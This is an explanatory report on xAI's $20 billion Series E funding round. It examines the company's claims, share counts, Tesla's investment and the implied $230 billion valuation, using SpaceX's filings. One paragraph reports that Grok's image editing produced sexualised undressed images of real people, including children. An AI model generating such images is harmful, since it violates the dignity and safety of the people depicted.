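# xAI's $20 billion Series E funding round of January 2026

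## What did xAI announce in January 2026?

On 6 January 2026 xAI, an artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk in 2023, announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. The company makes Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it, and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. It called the round its Series E, meaning the fifth lettered round in which it had sold new shares. The class of shares sold in the round is also called Series E. xAI (2026) wrote on its website that it had aimed for $15 billion and had "upsized" the round, meaning it sold more than planned.

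In its post, xAI named eight investors and mentioned others without naming them. Four were American investment firms: Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity Management & Research Company and Baron Capital Group. Two were from the Gulf: the Qatar Investment Authority, a state-owned investment fund, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The other two were the chip designer Nvidia and Cisco Investments, an arm of the network equipment maker Cisco. xAI intended to spend the money on data centers, AI products "reaching billions of users" and research, but gave no amount for any of them.

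SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI four weeks later, effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX then had to publish a prospectus for its stock market listing, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes several details missing from the January post.

### xAI before the round

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, according to Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X in all-stock deal* (2025), and announced it that July. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported at the launch that he had hinted for months at an alternative to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. xAI's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", and its staff came from established AI developers. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 and was selling the Grok 4 series by the time of the Series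 E.

xAI bought X on 28 March 2025. Musk wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt), which makes a combined $113 billion. It was an all-stock purchase, and SpaceX later put the exchange rate at 2.776 xAI shares for each share of X. The parent company took the name XAI Holdings.

Musk controlled both sides of this deal, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) pointed out, and SpaceX's accounts treat it as a transaction between companies "under common control". Independent parties therefore did not negotiate the $80 billion and $33 billion figures. Because of the purchase, the Series E investors were buying a stake in a company that combined an AI developer with a social network and carried the network's debts.

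*Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (Ortutay, 2025) noted that X and xAI were privately held and did not have to publish their finances. That was still true of xAI in January 2026, so outsiders had little to check its post against.

### How a late private funding round works

A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. To raise a large sum, the company usually creates a new class of shares, agrees on a price with a small group of investors and sells the shares to them directly. Companies letter these classes in order, so a company selling Series E shares has normally done this several times before. xAI's share price rose with each series, from $1.00 for Series A to $75.46 for Series E.

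The investors normally receive preferred stock. If the company is sold or winds up, preferred stockholders get their money before common stockholders, who are typically founders and employees. The amount due to preferred stockholders first is the liquidation preference. They can also convert their preferred shares into common shares, which they will want to do if the company has done well.

The price of a new share also implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares that existed before the round. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

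In an invented example, a company has 80 million shares, and investors agree to pay $10 each for 20 million new preferred shares. The pre-money valuation is $800 million, the investors put in $200 million, and the post-money valuation is $1 billion, of which they own 20%. If a buyer later pays only $500 million for the company, a 20% share would be $100 million, so the investors use their liquidation preference to take back their $200 million. The other shareholders divide the remaining $300 million, or $3.75 a share. If the buyer pays $3 billion instead, the investors convert their preferred shares and collect $600 million.

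The example also shows why a headline valuation slightly overstates what most companies are worth. It applies the price of the newest preferred shares to every share, even though common shares lack the same protection.

xAI's preferred stock followed this pattern. In a sale or winding-up, each holder could claim the original price plus any dividends declared but not yet paid, or the value of the shares after conversion, whichever was greater. Holders could convert whenever they liked, and a sufficiently large stock market listing would convert the shares automatically. Series A carried ten votes a share. Series E, like the other later series, carried one, so the new money bought a good deal less influence than its size might suggest.

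The $20 billion round was about as large as xAI's previous four combined. The shares xAI had issued in Series A to D come to about $20.4 billion at their original prices, calculated from figures in the prospectus. A round of this size was less unusual among xAI's rivals. OpenAI had raised $40 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised $13 billion that September, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round*.

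xAI put Nvidia and Cisco in a separate category, as strategic investors. A strategic investor is a company that invests partly because it does business with the company it funds. A pension fund or a mutual fund profits from a round only if its shares gain value or pay dividends. A supplier can profit from the shares and also from the orders that the money pays for.

### What the claims measure

Most of the post listed what xAI had achieved in 2025. In the boldest item, xAI wrote that it had ended the year with "over one million H100 GPU equivalents" at Colossus I and II, its data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The H100 is an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI models.

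An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power, not a count of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. If many of xAI's chips were newer than the H100, the million equivalents it claimed could be far fewer than a million chips.

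xAI published neither a chip count nor its method of conversion. The unit also describes what the hardware could do at full speed, which leaves open how much of it was busy, and the post did not separate chips that xAI owned from chips that it rented. Even with a generous discount for all this, the growth was large: Colossus had started up in September 2024 with 100,000 GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026).

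The further claim of a "decisive compute advantage" is harder to accept. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. xAI's one million would be roughly a fifteenth of that, if the company counted the same way. xAI also described Colossus I and II as the world's largest AI supercomputers, which could be true of individual sites even if another company had more computing power overall. In the prospectus, where a misstatement can bring legal liability, SpaceX qualified that description with the words "what we believe to be".

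xAI reported a reach of "approximately 600 million monthly active users across the 𝕏 and Grok apps". That number combines Grok, then barely two years old, with X, a social network nearly two decades old. The Decoder remarked that the number for Grok alone, which would be comparable to ChatGPT's, was probably much smaller. Another reason for doubt is that Musk had already credited X alone with more than 600 million active users in March 2025, as Saudi Gazette reported when xAI bought it.

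Five months after the announcement, SpaceX published a lower count, this time with a definition. It defines a monthly active user as someone with a registered account who has used X or Grok at least once in the previous 30 days, and it tries not to count people twice if they use both. The two services had about 520 million users on 31 December 2025, 13% fewer than the 600 million in xAI's post a week later. About 89 million of them, or 17%, had used Grok's AI features. By 31 March 2026, the figures had risen to 550 million and 117 million.

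| | xAI's post, 6 January 2026 | SpaceX prospectus, for 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of X and Grok combined | about 600 million | about 520 million |
| Of these, users of Grok's AI features | not given | about 89 million |

xAI may have reached its higher number by adding the users of the two apps together without removing the overlap. It gave no definition in January, so the gap does not prove that it invented the number. In covering the prospectus, Social Media Today wrongly reported the 550 million as users of X alone, but SpaceX's definition covers both services. The 89 million is the more useful figure for judging xAI as an AI company.

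The third claim that drew attention was that Grok 5, the next main model, was "currently in training", the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's internal numerical values until it performs well. xAI did not specify in the statement how far training had progressed, and SiliconANGLE noted that the company had neither given a launch date nor described the model's capabilities.

Other items in the list were closer to advertising. xAI called Grok Voice, its speech product, "the most intelligent voice agent" without citing a test, and said it had "millions" of users across the Grok app and Tesla cars. xAI also wrote that it had trained the Grok 4 models with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, using as much computing power as developers usually spend on the first phase of training, which is normally much larger. That would be a real and expensive technical choice,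 but the post included no figures for it.

xAI also praised Grok Imagine, its system for making and editing images and video. The timing was awkward. Since late 2025 people had been using Grok's image editing to undress others in photographs, and The Decoder reported that such pictures, of celebrities and of ordinary young women, had flooded X. One user found that Grok would make them of children too. A day after the announcement Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, set the $20 billion beside this controversy and wrote that xAI had not reined in serious problems with its chatbot. xAI's post did not mention them.

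### What xAI left out

When Reuters emailed xAI for comment, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies" (Srivastava, 2026, *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round*).

The most obvious omission was xAI's valuation. Companies often publish one with a round of this size because a high valuation helps them recruit and raise the next round. SiliconANGLE instead cited a CNBC report from November 2025 that the round would value xAI at $230 billion, and The Decoder guessed that the final figure was higher. Without a share price or a share count, outsiders could not calculate what fraction of xAI the new investors had bought.

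xAI did not disclose how much each investor had put in, either. The order of the names in the post is no guide, and a list of eight can conceal one very large cheque and seven modest ones. The only individual figure in circulation was Nvidia's. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), the chip designer had planned to invest as much as $2 billion, which is a plan and not a confirmed payment.

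xAI wrote that it had "completed" the round, but it did not say when the money arrived or give a schedule for spending it. In large rounds, the cash can arrive long after the announcement. SiliconANGLE noted that, a week before xAI's post, OpenAI had reportedly received $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank as part of the $40 billion round that the two had announced nine months earlier. xAI had issued much of its Series E stock before its announcement, since the prospectus shows that stock as outstanding at the end of 2025.

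xAI did not say in its January post how much of the $20 billion, if any, was debt rather than equity, and this omission affects the meaning of the figure more than any other. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) had described a $20 billion financing, also involving Nvidia, that combined the two. The debt was to sit in a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction, which would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus II. Lenders expect repayment with interest, and this debt was tied to particular chips, whereas xAI could spend the proceeds of a share sale on whatever it chose. Readers could not tell from the January post whether its $20 billion was the same money that Bloomberg had described.

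## How was the $20 billion made up?

The $20 billion Series E was a sale of stock, separate from the plan that included the borrowing Bloomberg had described in October. xAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, called the round an equity financing in the title of a notice it published the day after the announcement, *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026).

Some coverage in January nevertheless mixed debt with the equity. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $20 Bn in Series E Round* (2026) listed a "$12.5bn GPU-backed debt vehicle" among the features of the round. The share counts in SpaceX's prospectus show that the $20 billion could not have included $12.5 billion of debt, which would have left at most $7.5 billion for stock. By 31 December 2025, xAI had already issued $13.5 billion of Series E preferred stock, at $75.46 a share.

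The difference between equity and debt mattered to xAI because it was already paying a lot to borrow. In June 2025 it had sold $3 billion of notes at 12.5% annual interest. At that rate, interest on $20 billion of debt would be $2.5 billion a year. SpaceX's AI segment, which covers both xAI and X, had revenue of only $3.2 billion in 2025. The Series E carried no interest and had no repayment date.

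SpaceX's balance sheet lists the Series E with the other preferred stock, between liabilities and shareholders' equity, because a takeover that xAI could not fully control could have entitled the holders to a payout. Accountants therefore treat preferred stock as slightly more like debt than common stock is, but xAI owed its holders no scheduled payments.

### How many shares xAI sold, and when

At the end of 2025, xAI's articles of incorporation, which set out its classes of stock, allowed it to issue 265.0 million Series E shares. At $75.46 each, those shares would bring in $19.997 billion. This is so close to $20 billion that xAI had probably settled on the larger size by New Year's Eve, a week before it told the public. The original target of $15 billion would have required only about 199 million shares.

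Authorized shares are the ones a company is allowed to sell. On 31 December, xAI had 179.2 million Series E shares outstanding, worth $13.52 billion at the issue price. So it had sold about two thirds of the round before the announcement, but less than its original target.

The rest is harder to trace. SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 include 78 million new preferred shares, issued for $5.87 billion, but don't specify the series. The price suggests they were Series E shares. It works out at about $75.24 each, which matches the Series E price of $75.46 after allowing for rounding in the share count. xAI's next most expensive class, Series D, had cost $36.56, and the number of SpaceX's own preferred shares did not grow during the quarter.

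The merger figures support this. xAI had 1,911 million preferred shares of all classes at the end of December. Adding the 78 million new shares and subtracting the 2 million preferred shares that the company bought back in the quarter gives 1,987 million, the same number that turned into SpaceX stock when SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026.

So the 78 million shares xAI issued between 1 January and 2 February were almost certainly Series E shares. SpaceX does not say how many were issued before the announcement and how many after. Some of the money may not have arrived when xAI called the round "completed".

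| Series E stock | Shares | Amount at or near $75.46 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized at 31 December 2025 | 265.0 million | $20.00 billion (calculated) |
| Outstanding at 31 December 2025 | 179.2 million | $13.52 billion |
| Issued from 1 January to 2 February 2026 | about 78 million | $5.87 billion |
| Total issued | about 257 million (calculated) | $19.39 billion (calculated) |

The total is about $0.6 billion, or 3%, short of $20 billion. Shares held by SpaceX don't explain the gap as of the end of 2025, when the issued and outstanding counts for Series E were the same. The accounts exclude such holdings from the outstanding count, as they do for the roughly $2 billion of Series D that SpaceX had bought (calculated from the share counts), because one part of the combined company held that stock in another.

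More likely, xAI rounded up, or some investors had promised money but not yet paid it when the merger took effect. SpaceX received $8.32 billion from selling stock in the first quarter. Subtracting the $5.87 billion and another $2 billion from Tesla leaves about $450 million. Some of that could have come from late Series E investors, but SpaceX does not identify the buyers, and it is too little to fill the whole gap.

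### What a Series E share entitled its owner to

Each share had a stated dividend of $3.77 a year, or 5% of its price. xAI's board could choose not to pay it, and skipped dividends did not accumulate. If they had, xAI would have owed $11.31 a share after three years without a payment before it could pay common stockholders anything. Whenever xAI did pay a dividend, Series E holders would be paid before common stockholders and would then share in any further payment as if they had converted to common stock. xAI had declared no dividends on any of its preferred stock by the end of 2025, so Series E investors are very unlikely to have bought the shares for the income.

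The liquidation preference was more valuable, especially to the latest investors, who had paid the most. If someone had bought xAI at a price that left $40 for each common share, Series B investors, who had paid $11.97, would have converted to common stock and taken the $40. Series E investors would have kept their preferred stock and claimed $75.46 a share.

This protection had a limit. All of xAI's preferred stock together had a claim to $31.7 billion at the end of 2025, and if a buyer had paid less than that, Series E investors would apparently have had to share the shortfall with the other preferred stockholders. Most later series of SpaceX's own preferred stock rank ahead of earlier ones, but the prospectus gives no such ranking for xAI's.

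Each preferred share would convert into a number of common shares equal to its original price divided by its "conversion price". When the two prices were equal, one preferred share would become one common share. The conversion price could fall after certain later sales of cheaper stock, which would partly compensate investors who had bought at a high price. If it had dropped to $60, for example, each Series E share would have become about 1.26 common shares.

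The 750 million Series A shares outstanding had originally sold for only $750 million, but at ten votes each they had about 29 times as many votes as the roughly 257 million Series E shares.

### From $10 billion to $20 billion

Journalists reported on xAI's fundraising for six months before the announcement, and Musk denied their reports at least three times. He first did so in July 2025, when xAI had just raised $10 billion, half of it as debt. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025) reported that xAI was moving to raise another $10 billion. Musk wrote on X the same day, "xAI is not seeking funding right now. We have plenty of capital."

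On 19 September, CNBC reported a $10 billion round at a post-money valuation of $200 billion. Musk called the report "fake news" and again wrote that xAI was not raising capital "right now", according to *Musk says xAI is not raising capital after CNBC report* (The Financial Express, 2025).

Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that day, citing a person familiar with the deal, that xAI had already raised the money. The investors included Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Saudi prince Al Waleed bin Talal, through his company Kingdom Holding. A second person said that xAI also wanted to borrow $3.5 billion for data centers.

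The prospectus lists no separate class of preferred stock that fits this September round. xAI's classes go straight from Series D at $36.56 to Series E at $75.46. If investors did commit $10 billion in September, that money probably went into the Series E.

Bloomberg's October report of $20 billion then introduced a plan to combine about $7.5 billion of equity with up to $12.5 billion of debt (*Nvidia to invest in Musk’s xAI as part of US$20bil funding*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Quartz explained that the special purpose vehicle would owe the debt and xAI would lease the chips for five years.

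According to Bloomberg Law, the equity was also to go into the vehicle. If so, the equity investors would have owned part of a chip-leasing business, and xAI would have received the use of chips instead of cash. An xAI subsidiary did sign a chip lease that October. SpaceX's accounts record it as about $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025, separately from the Series E.

In November, reports began to describe the round as a plain sale of shares. CNBC reported on the 13th that xAI was raising $15 billion in a Series E, combining the $10 billion from September with another $5 billion. Musk responded with one word, "false", according to The Star's *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025).

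The following week, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, gave investors the terms. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that xAI would raise $15 billion in new equity at a $230 billion valuation. It was unclear whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. On 25 November, CNBC's sources said it was pre-money, in a story carried by Newsio, *Musk’s xAI to close $15 billion funding round in December* (2025). The sources expected xAI to finish allocating the shares that day and close the round on 19 December.

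According to the prospectus, xAI had issued $13.5 billion of Series E stock by the end of December, close to the $15 billion that CNBC's sources expected in November. The total later rose to $20 billion, the same as the October figure, which helps explain why readers confused the two deals.

Musk's denials are a poor guide to what was happening. Two of them included the words "right now" and might have been literally true if xAI was still discussing terms. The third may have referred to one detail of CNBC's story, such as the valuation. But the Series E came within weeks, so it would have been wrong to take "false" to mean that no round was coming.

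### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, agreed on 16 January 2026 to buy about $2 billion of Series E stock, ten days after xAI announced the round. Tesla disclosed the agreement in a shareholder update on 28 January, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). Tesla described the purchase as part of xAI's "recent publicly-disclosed financing round" and said the terms were consistent with those of the other investors.

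Tesla's shareholders had already considered whether the company should invest in xAI. Tesla North's *Musk’s xAI Hits $200 Billion Valuation with $10 Billion Raise* (2025) gave 6 November 2025 as the date of the vote, at the same meeting as a vote on a $1 trillion pay package for Musk. The xAI proposal was nonbinding (Storyboard18, 2026), so the result did not prevent the board from investing.

According to Capacity's *Elon Musk doubles down on himself* (2026), shareholders had reportedly voted against Tesla's investment. EVmagz also described the vote as a defeat, but said it concerned a larger potential investment than the one Tesla eventually made.

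Musk had a conflict of interest because he controlled xAI while also serving as Tesla's chief executive and owning about 20% of Tesla. Some Tesla shareholders were already suing him for founding xAI, Electrek noted, accusing him of breaching his fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a company's leaders to act in its interests. Tesla paid the same price as outside investors, which reduces the risk that it overpaid to help another of Musk's companies but doesn't settle whether it should have put $2 billion into xAI at all.

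Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, defended the investment on a call with analysts by pointing out that Tesla's cars already used Grok. So far, however, most of the money between the two companies had gone from xAI to Tesla. In 2025, xAI bought $506 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, and recorded $2 million of revenue from Tesla. Capacity called the investment "a circular deal". That is partly fair, since Tesla was funding a customer, but xAI's battery purchases in 2025 were only about a quarter of the $2 billion Tesla invested.

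Tesla's purchase of Series E stock needed regulatory approval, and the xAI merger took effect before the waiting period ended, so Tesla never owned any of the stock. Its right to buy Series E shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares, which it received on 12 March 2026.

The number of those shares confirms what Tesla had told its shareholders about the price. $2 billion buys about 26.5 million Series E shares at $75.46 each. Converting them at the same rate as the other investors' shares, and adjusting for a later stock split, gives 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, exactly the number in the prospectus.

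Tesla describes its $2 billion investment as part of the Series E, which is correct in terms of price and class of stock. But at least $1.4 billion of it was on top of the $20 billion that xAI had announced, because the other investors' shares came to $19.39 billion and Tesla's money brings the total to $21.39 billion. Tesla's shares also would not have fitted under the limit on authorized shares in force at the end of December. After the sales to other investors, only about 8 million of the 265.0 million authorized shares remained, less than a third of what Tesla had agreed to buy.

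## How did xAI come to be valued at about $230 billion?

The $230 billion figure comes from news reports in November 2025, when xAI was still negotiating the Series E. xAI never confirmed it, but SpaceX's filings support it as a pre-money valuation. Excluding the Series E, all of xAI's shares and employee stock awards come to $230.2 billion at $75.46 each (calculated). The Series E brings the total to about $250 billion.

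### Where the figure came from

The Wall Street Journal published the $230 billion figure first, on 18 November, according to Republic World's *Musk’s xAI In Advanced Talks To Raise $15 Billion* (2025), although SiliconANGLE credited it to CNBC in January. CNBC's first story about the Series E, on 13 November, cited the $200 billion valuation from September, according to DealStreetAsia's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $15b Series E funding*.

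The reported valuation had therefore risen by $30 billion in under a week. Based on the January 2026 share count, a $10 billion round at a $200 billion post-money valuation would have priced the shares at roughly $62, well below the Series E price. The September investors may have agreed only to broad terms, or may have accepted a higher price later.

CNBC had specified that the $230 billion was pre-money, but by January some reports were less clear. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion* (2026) cited two people who said the round could push the valuation above $230 billion, which xAI had been "on track to hit" when it was raising $15 billion. That sounds like a post-money figure. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, wrote that xAI had closed the round at a $230 billion valuation, without saying whether that was pre-money or post-money.

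CNBC's sources seem to have been well informed. They expected the round to close on 19 December, and SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for its acquisition of xAI, gives that date for the Series E purchase agreement.

### Pre-money or post-money?

Investors who put in $20 billion received 8% of xAI if $230 billion was the pre-money valuation, or 8.7% if it was post-money. In the post-money case, xAI was valued at $210 billion before the investment.

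At $75.46 a share, $230 billion corresponds to about 3.05 billion shares and $250 billion to about 3.31 billion. The difference, 265 million, matches the number of Series E shares that xAI had authorized by the end of 2025. This is a weak test, though, because $20 billion buys 265 million shares at that price at any valuation. Counting xAI's shares is a better test.

The merger agreement makes this possible, since it lists all of xAI's stock as of 30 January 2026.

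| xAI stock at 30 January 2026 | Shares | Value at $75.46 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Common stock | 1,150.0 million | $86.8 billion |
| Series A to D preferred stock | 1,786.8 million | $134.8 billion |
| Options, stock units and warrants | 113.6 million | $8.6 billion |
| **Total before the Series E** | **3,050.4 million** | **$230.2 billion** |
| Series E, without Tesla's purchase | 262.8 million | $19.8 billion |
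| **Total after the Series E** | **3,313.2 million** | **$250.0 billion** |

Options give employees the right to buy shares at a set price, and stock units are promises to give them shares later. Investors usually price a private company using a fully diluted share count, which includes both because they will probably turn into shares.

By 30 January, xAI had issued 254.2 million Series E shares and had promised another 35.1 million, worth $2.65 billion, to investors who had not yet completed their purchases. The promised shares probably include Tesla's $2 billion investment, in which case other investors still owed $650 million. That would account for most of the gap between the value of the stock xAI had issued and the $20 billion it had announced.

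The share counts fit a pre-money valuation of $230 billion almost exactly, but this is an inference. The counts are from late January, and the number of employee awards may have changed since investors agreed on the price. The result also depends on which awards the investors included. Without options, stock units or warrants, the pre-money valuation would be $221.6 billion. Some investors also count shares that a company has set aside for future awards, which would raise the valuation to about $246 billion.

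None of these counts is consistent with a post-money valuation of $230 billion. Even without the employee awards, the shares xAI had issued by 30 January, including the Series E, come to $240.8 billion. xAI would have needed at least 140 million fewer shares for $230 billion to be the post-money valuation.

Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, reported that the SpaceX merger valued xAI at $250 billion, the same as the post-money total in the table, though this was not an independent estimate of xAI's worth. SpaceX offered eligible xAI employees $75.46 a share in cash. The exchange rate for everyone else gives the same price, since 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, at $526.59 each, is $75.46.

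Philyaw and Curriden call the $250 billion an "enterprise valuation", which normally means the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. The shares alone account for the $250 billion, so it probably leaves out the debt. According to a draft of its prospectus, SpaceX repaid about $17.7 billion in March 2026 for loans, notes and interest it had taken on with X and xAI, not counting penalties for early repayment. Including that debt would put the enterprise value at about $268 billion, before subtracting xAI's cash.

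The SpaceX draft also provides a rough check on the share count. SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares in the merger, including Tesla's, which corresponds to about 3.09 billion xAI shares. That is fewer than in the table, as expected, because SpaceX canceled the xAI stock it already owned, paid some employees in cash and replaced unvested awards with its own.

### How the share price rose from $1.00 to $75.46

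xAI's first known fundraising was small. Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, reported on a filing from December 2023 in which xAI was seeking $1 billion and had raised nearly $135 million. This was probably the Series A, since xAI eventually issued a billion Series A shares at $1.00 each. X held a quarter of them.

The Series B followed in May 2024, at almost 12 times the price. According to Fortune (2024), xAI announced $6 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, and Musk wrote that the company had been worth $18 billion before the investment. SpaceX's prospectus lists $7.0 billion of Series B stock, so xAI must have sold about $1 billion more at the same price.

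| | Date | Price per share | Stock sold | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | Around December 2023 | $1.00 | $1.0 billion | About $1.5 billion (calculated) |
| Series B | May 2024 | $11.97 | $7.0 billion | About $25 billion (calculated) |
| Series C | Between May and December 2024 | $21.65 | $6.0 billion | About $51 billion (calculated) |
| Purchase of X | March 2025 | – | – | $113 billion (Musk's figure) |
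| Series D | 2025, probably by July | $36.56 | $6.4 billion | About $112 billion (calculated) |
| Series E, without Tesla | December 2025 to early 2026 | $75.46 | $19.8 billion | About $250 billion (calculated) |

The early valuations are estimates. Dividing Musk's $18 billion figure by the Series B price gives about 1.5 billion shares before that round, and the estimates for Series A and C use this number. Those two estimates ignore any stock that xAI gave to employees between rounds. The Series D estimate uses the share count from January 2026, so it may be slightly too high.

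SpaceX's prospectus does not give an exact date for the Series D. xAI had sold no Series D stock by the end of 2024, and no other class of stock matches the $5 billion of equity that Bloomberg reported in July 2025.

The Series D valuation is close to the $113 billion that Musk put on xAI and X together when he merged them in March, so Series D investors seem to have accepted roughly his price. Series E investors paid 2.06 times as much per share, probably less than a year later.

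### How much of the increase came from the share price?

A company's total value can rise because each share is worth more, or because it issues more shares in return for cash or another business. Both happened at xAI between the Series B and the Series E. Its value rose about tenfold, from $25 billion to $250 billion, as its share price rose 6.3-fold and the number of shares increased by nearly 60%.

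| Source of the $225 billion increase | Amount (calculated) | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from Series C, D and E | $32 billion | 14% |
| X, at the value Musk gave it | $33 billion | 15% |
| Remainder, mostly the higher share price | $160 billion | 71% |

The split is approximate. The remainder includes new stock for employees, which increases the share count without bringing in much cash. The amount for X is probably too high, because X's assets included its 250 million xAI shares, and xAI gained nothing new by getting those back.

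Most of the $160 billion came at the end, when the rise in share price from the Series D to the Series E added $118.7 billion to the value of existing shares. This was almost six times the cash raised in the Series E, not counting Tesla's investment.

xAI's sales do not explain the jump. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment grew by only 22% in 2025. The value of the combined company went from 43 times its 2024 revenue, at Musk's $113 billion, to 72 times its 2025 revenue at $230 billion.

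A better explanation is that investors were paying more for AI developers in general. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, and OpenAI completed a share sale at a $500 billion valuation in October, according to Newsio. xAI's shareholders gained less that year than Anthropic's did. The New York Times, citing the data firm PitchBook, reported that AI companies received nearly two thirds of all venture capital funding in the first nine months of 2025.

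### What lenders charged in June 2025

xAI's lenders were much more cautious than its shareholders. The $5 billion that xAI borrowed in June 2025 consisted of $3 billion of notes and a $1 billion loan, both at a fixed 12.5%, and another $1 billion loan at a floating rate. The floating loan cost about the same, with an effective rate of 12.48% at the end of the year. Interest on all three came to roughly $625 million a year (calculated), or nearly a fifth of the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

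xAI had to pay 12.5% interest to borrow $5 billion, even though it was worth over $100 billion. Shareholders could accept a high chance of failure because they could make many times their money if xAI succeeded. Lenders could hope only for repayment with interest, and xAI was spending far more cash than its business produced. Social Media Today cited reports in November that it was using up $1 billion or more each month.

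Lenders became more confident in xAI during the second half of the year. At the end of December, SpaceX estimated the fair value of the $3 billion of notes at $3.17 billion, which implies that investors would by then have accepted a lower interest rate. The Series E money was probably one reason, since shareholders would have to lose all of it before lenders lost any of theirs.

### Revenue and losses

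The AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, including all of X's advertising and other revenue, so the $230 billion valuation was about 72 times that year's revenue. Other measures give very different multiples.

| Measure of revenue | Annual revenue | $230 billion as a multiple (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| AI segment, 2025 | $3.20 billion | 72 |
| AI segment, first quarter of 2026 times four | $3.27 billion | 70 |
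| Sacra's estimate for xAI and X at the end of 2025 | $3.8 billion | 61 |
| Sacra's estimate without X's advertising | $0.5 billion | 460 |

The $3.8 billion estimate comes from Asplund's Sacra article, *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. It looks too high given that the AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Asplund also wrote that revenue had grown 38-fold since 2024, but this compares the combined revenue of xAI and X with that of xAI alone. On a like-for-like basis, SpaceX's accounts show growth from $2.6 billion to $3.2 billion.

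The fairest multiple depends on how much one thinks X is worth. If X was still worth the $33 billion Musk had assigned it, investors were paying nearly $200 billion for an AI business with about $500 million in annual sales, or roughly 390 times revenue. However, the two businesses cannot be cleanly separated, because some people subscribe to X partly to use Grok.

OpenAI and Anthropic were valued at lower multiples of revenue than xAI. At xAI's multiple of 72, OpenAI's $500 billion valuation would have required only about $7 billion in annual revenue. The New York Times put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at nearly $1 trillion, which leaves at most about $270 billion for Anthropic. At the same multiple, that would have required less than $4 billion in annual revenue. By the end of 2025, both companies' annualized revenue was well above those levels.

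xAI's revenue grew slowly for an AI company, so growth is a weak justification for its high multiple. The AI segment's revenue rose by $581 million in 2025. Subscriptions to X and Grok accounted for $365 million of the increase, advertising for $116 million and data licensing for $88 million. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was only 12.5% higher than a year earlier. Subscriptions continued to grow, but advertising revenue fell by $100 million, which SpaceX attributed to an overhaul of its advertising system.

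Costs grew much faster. The segment spent $9.6 billion in 2025, about three times its revenue, and its operating loss rose from $1.6 billion to $6.4 billion. Research and development accounted for most of the increase, mainly because of the cost of computing. Some of the loss had little to do with AI, including $487 million of restructuring charges, mostly for a settlement with former Twitter employees.

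The loss was also larger than the cash that day-to-day operations used. SpaceX reports a loss of $1.2 billion for the segment before depreciation, stock awards and restructuring. That smaller figure understates the costs of a company like xAI, because the cost of its chips shows up in the accounts as depreciation, and it will have to keep buying chips.

### Why investors might pay this much

The most plausible argument for the price is that xAI's 2025 sales were a poor guide to its future sales, because the company had spent the year building computing capacity for products that would come later. *xAI talks to investors about raising 15 billion at a 230 billion* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that xAI planned to expand Colossus from 200,000 to one million GPUs and that its internal projections showed positive cash flow within three years.

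SpaceX was less specific once it had to publish a prospectus. It expected "a multi-year investment horizon" before the AI segment made a sustained profit, even excluding depreciation. It did repeat the claim that xAI could build quickly, calling its speed and cost efficiency unprecedented. Speed is valuable because chips lose value as newer ones come out, so a data center that opens a year late misses part of its chips' useful life.

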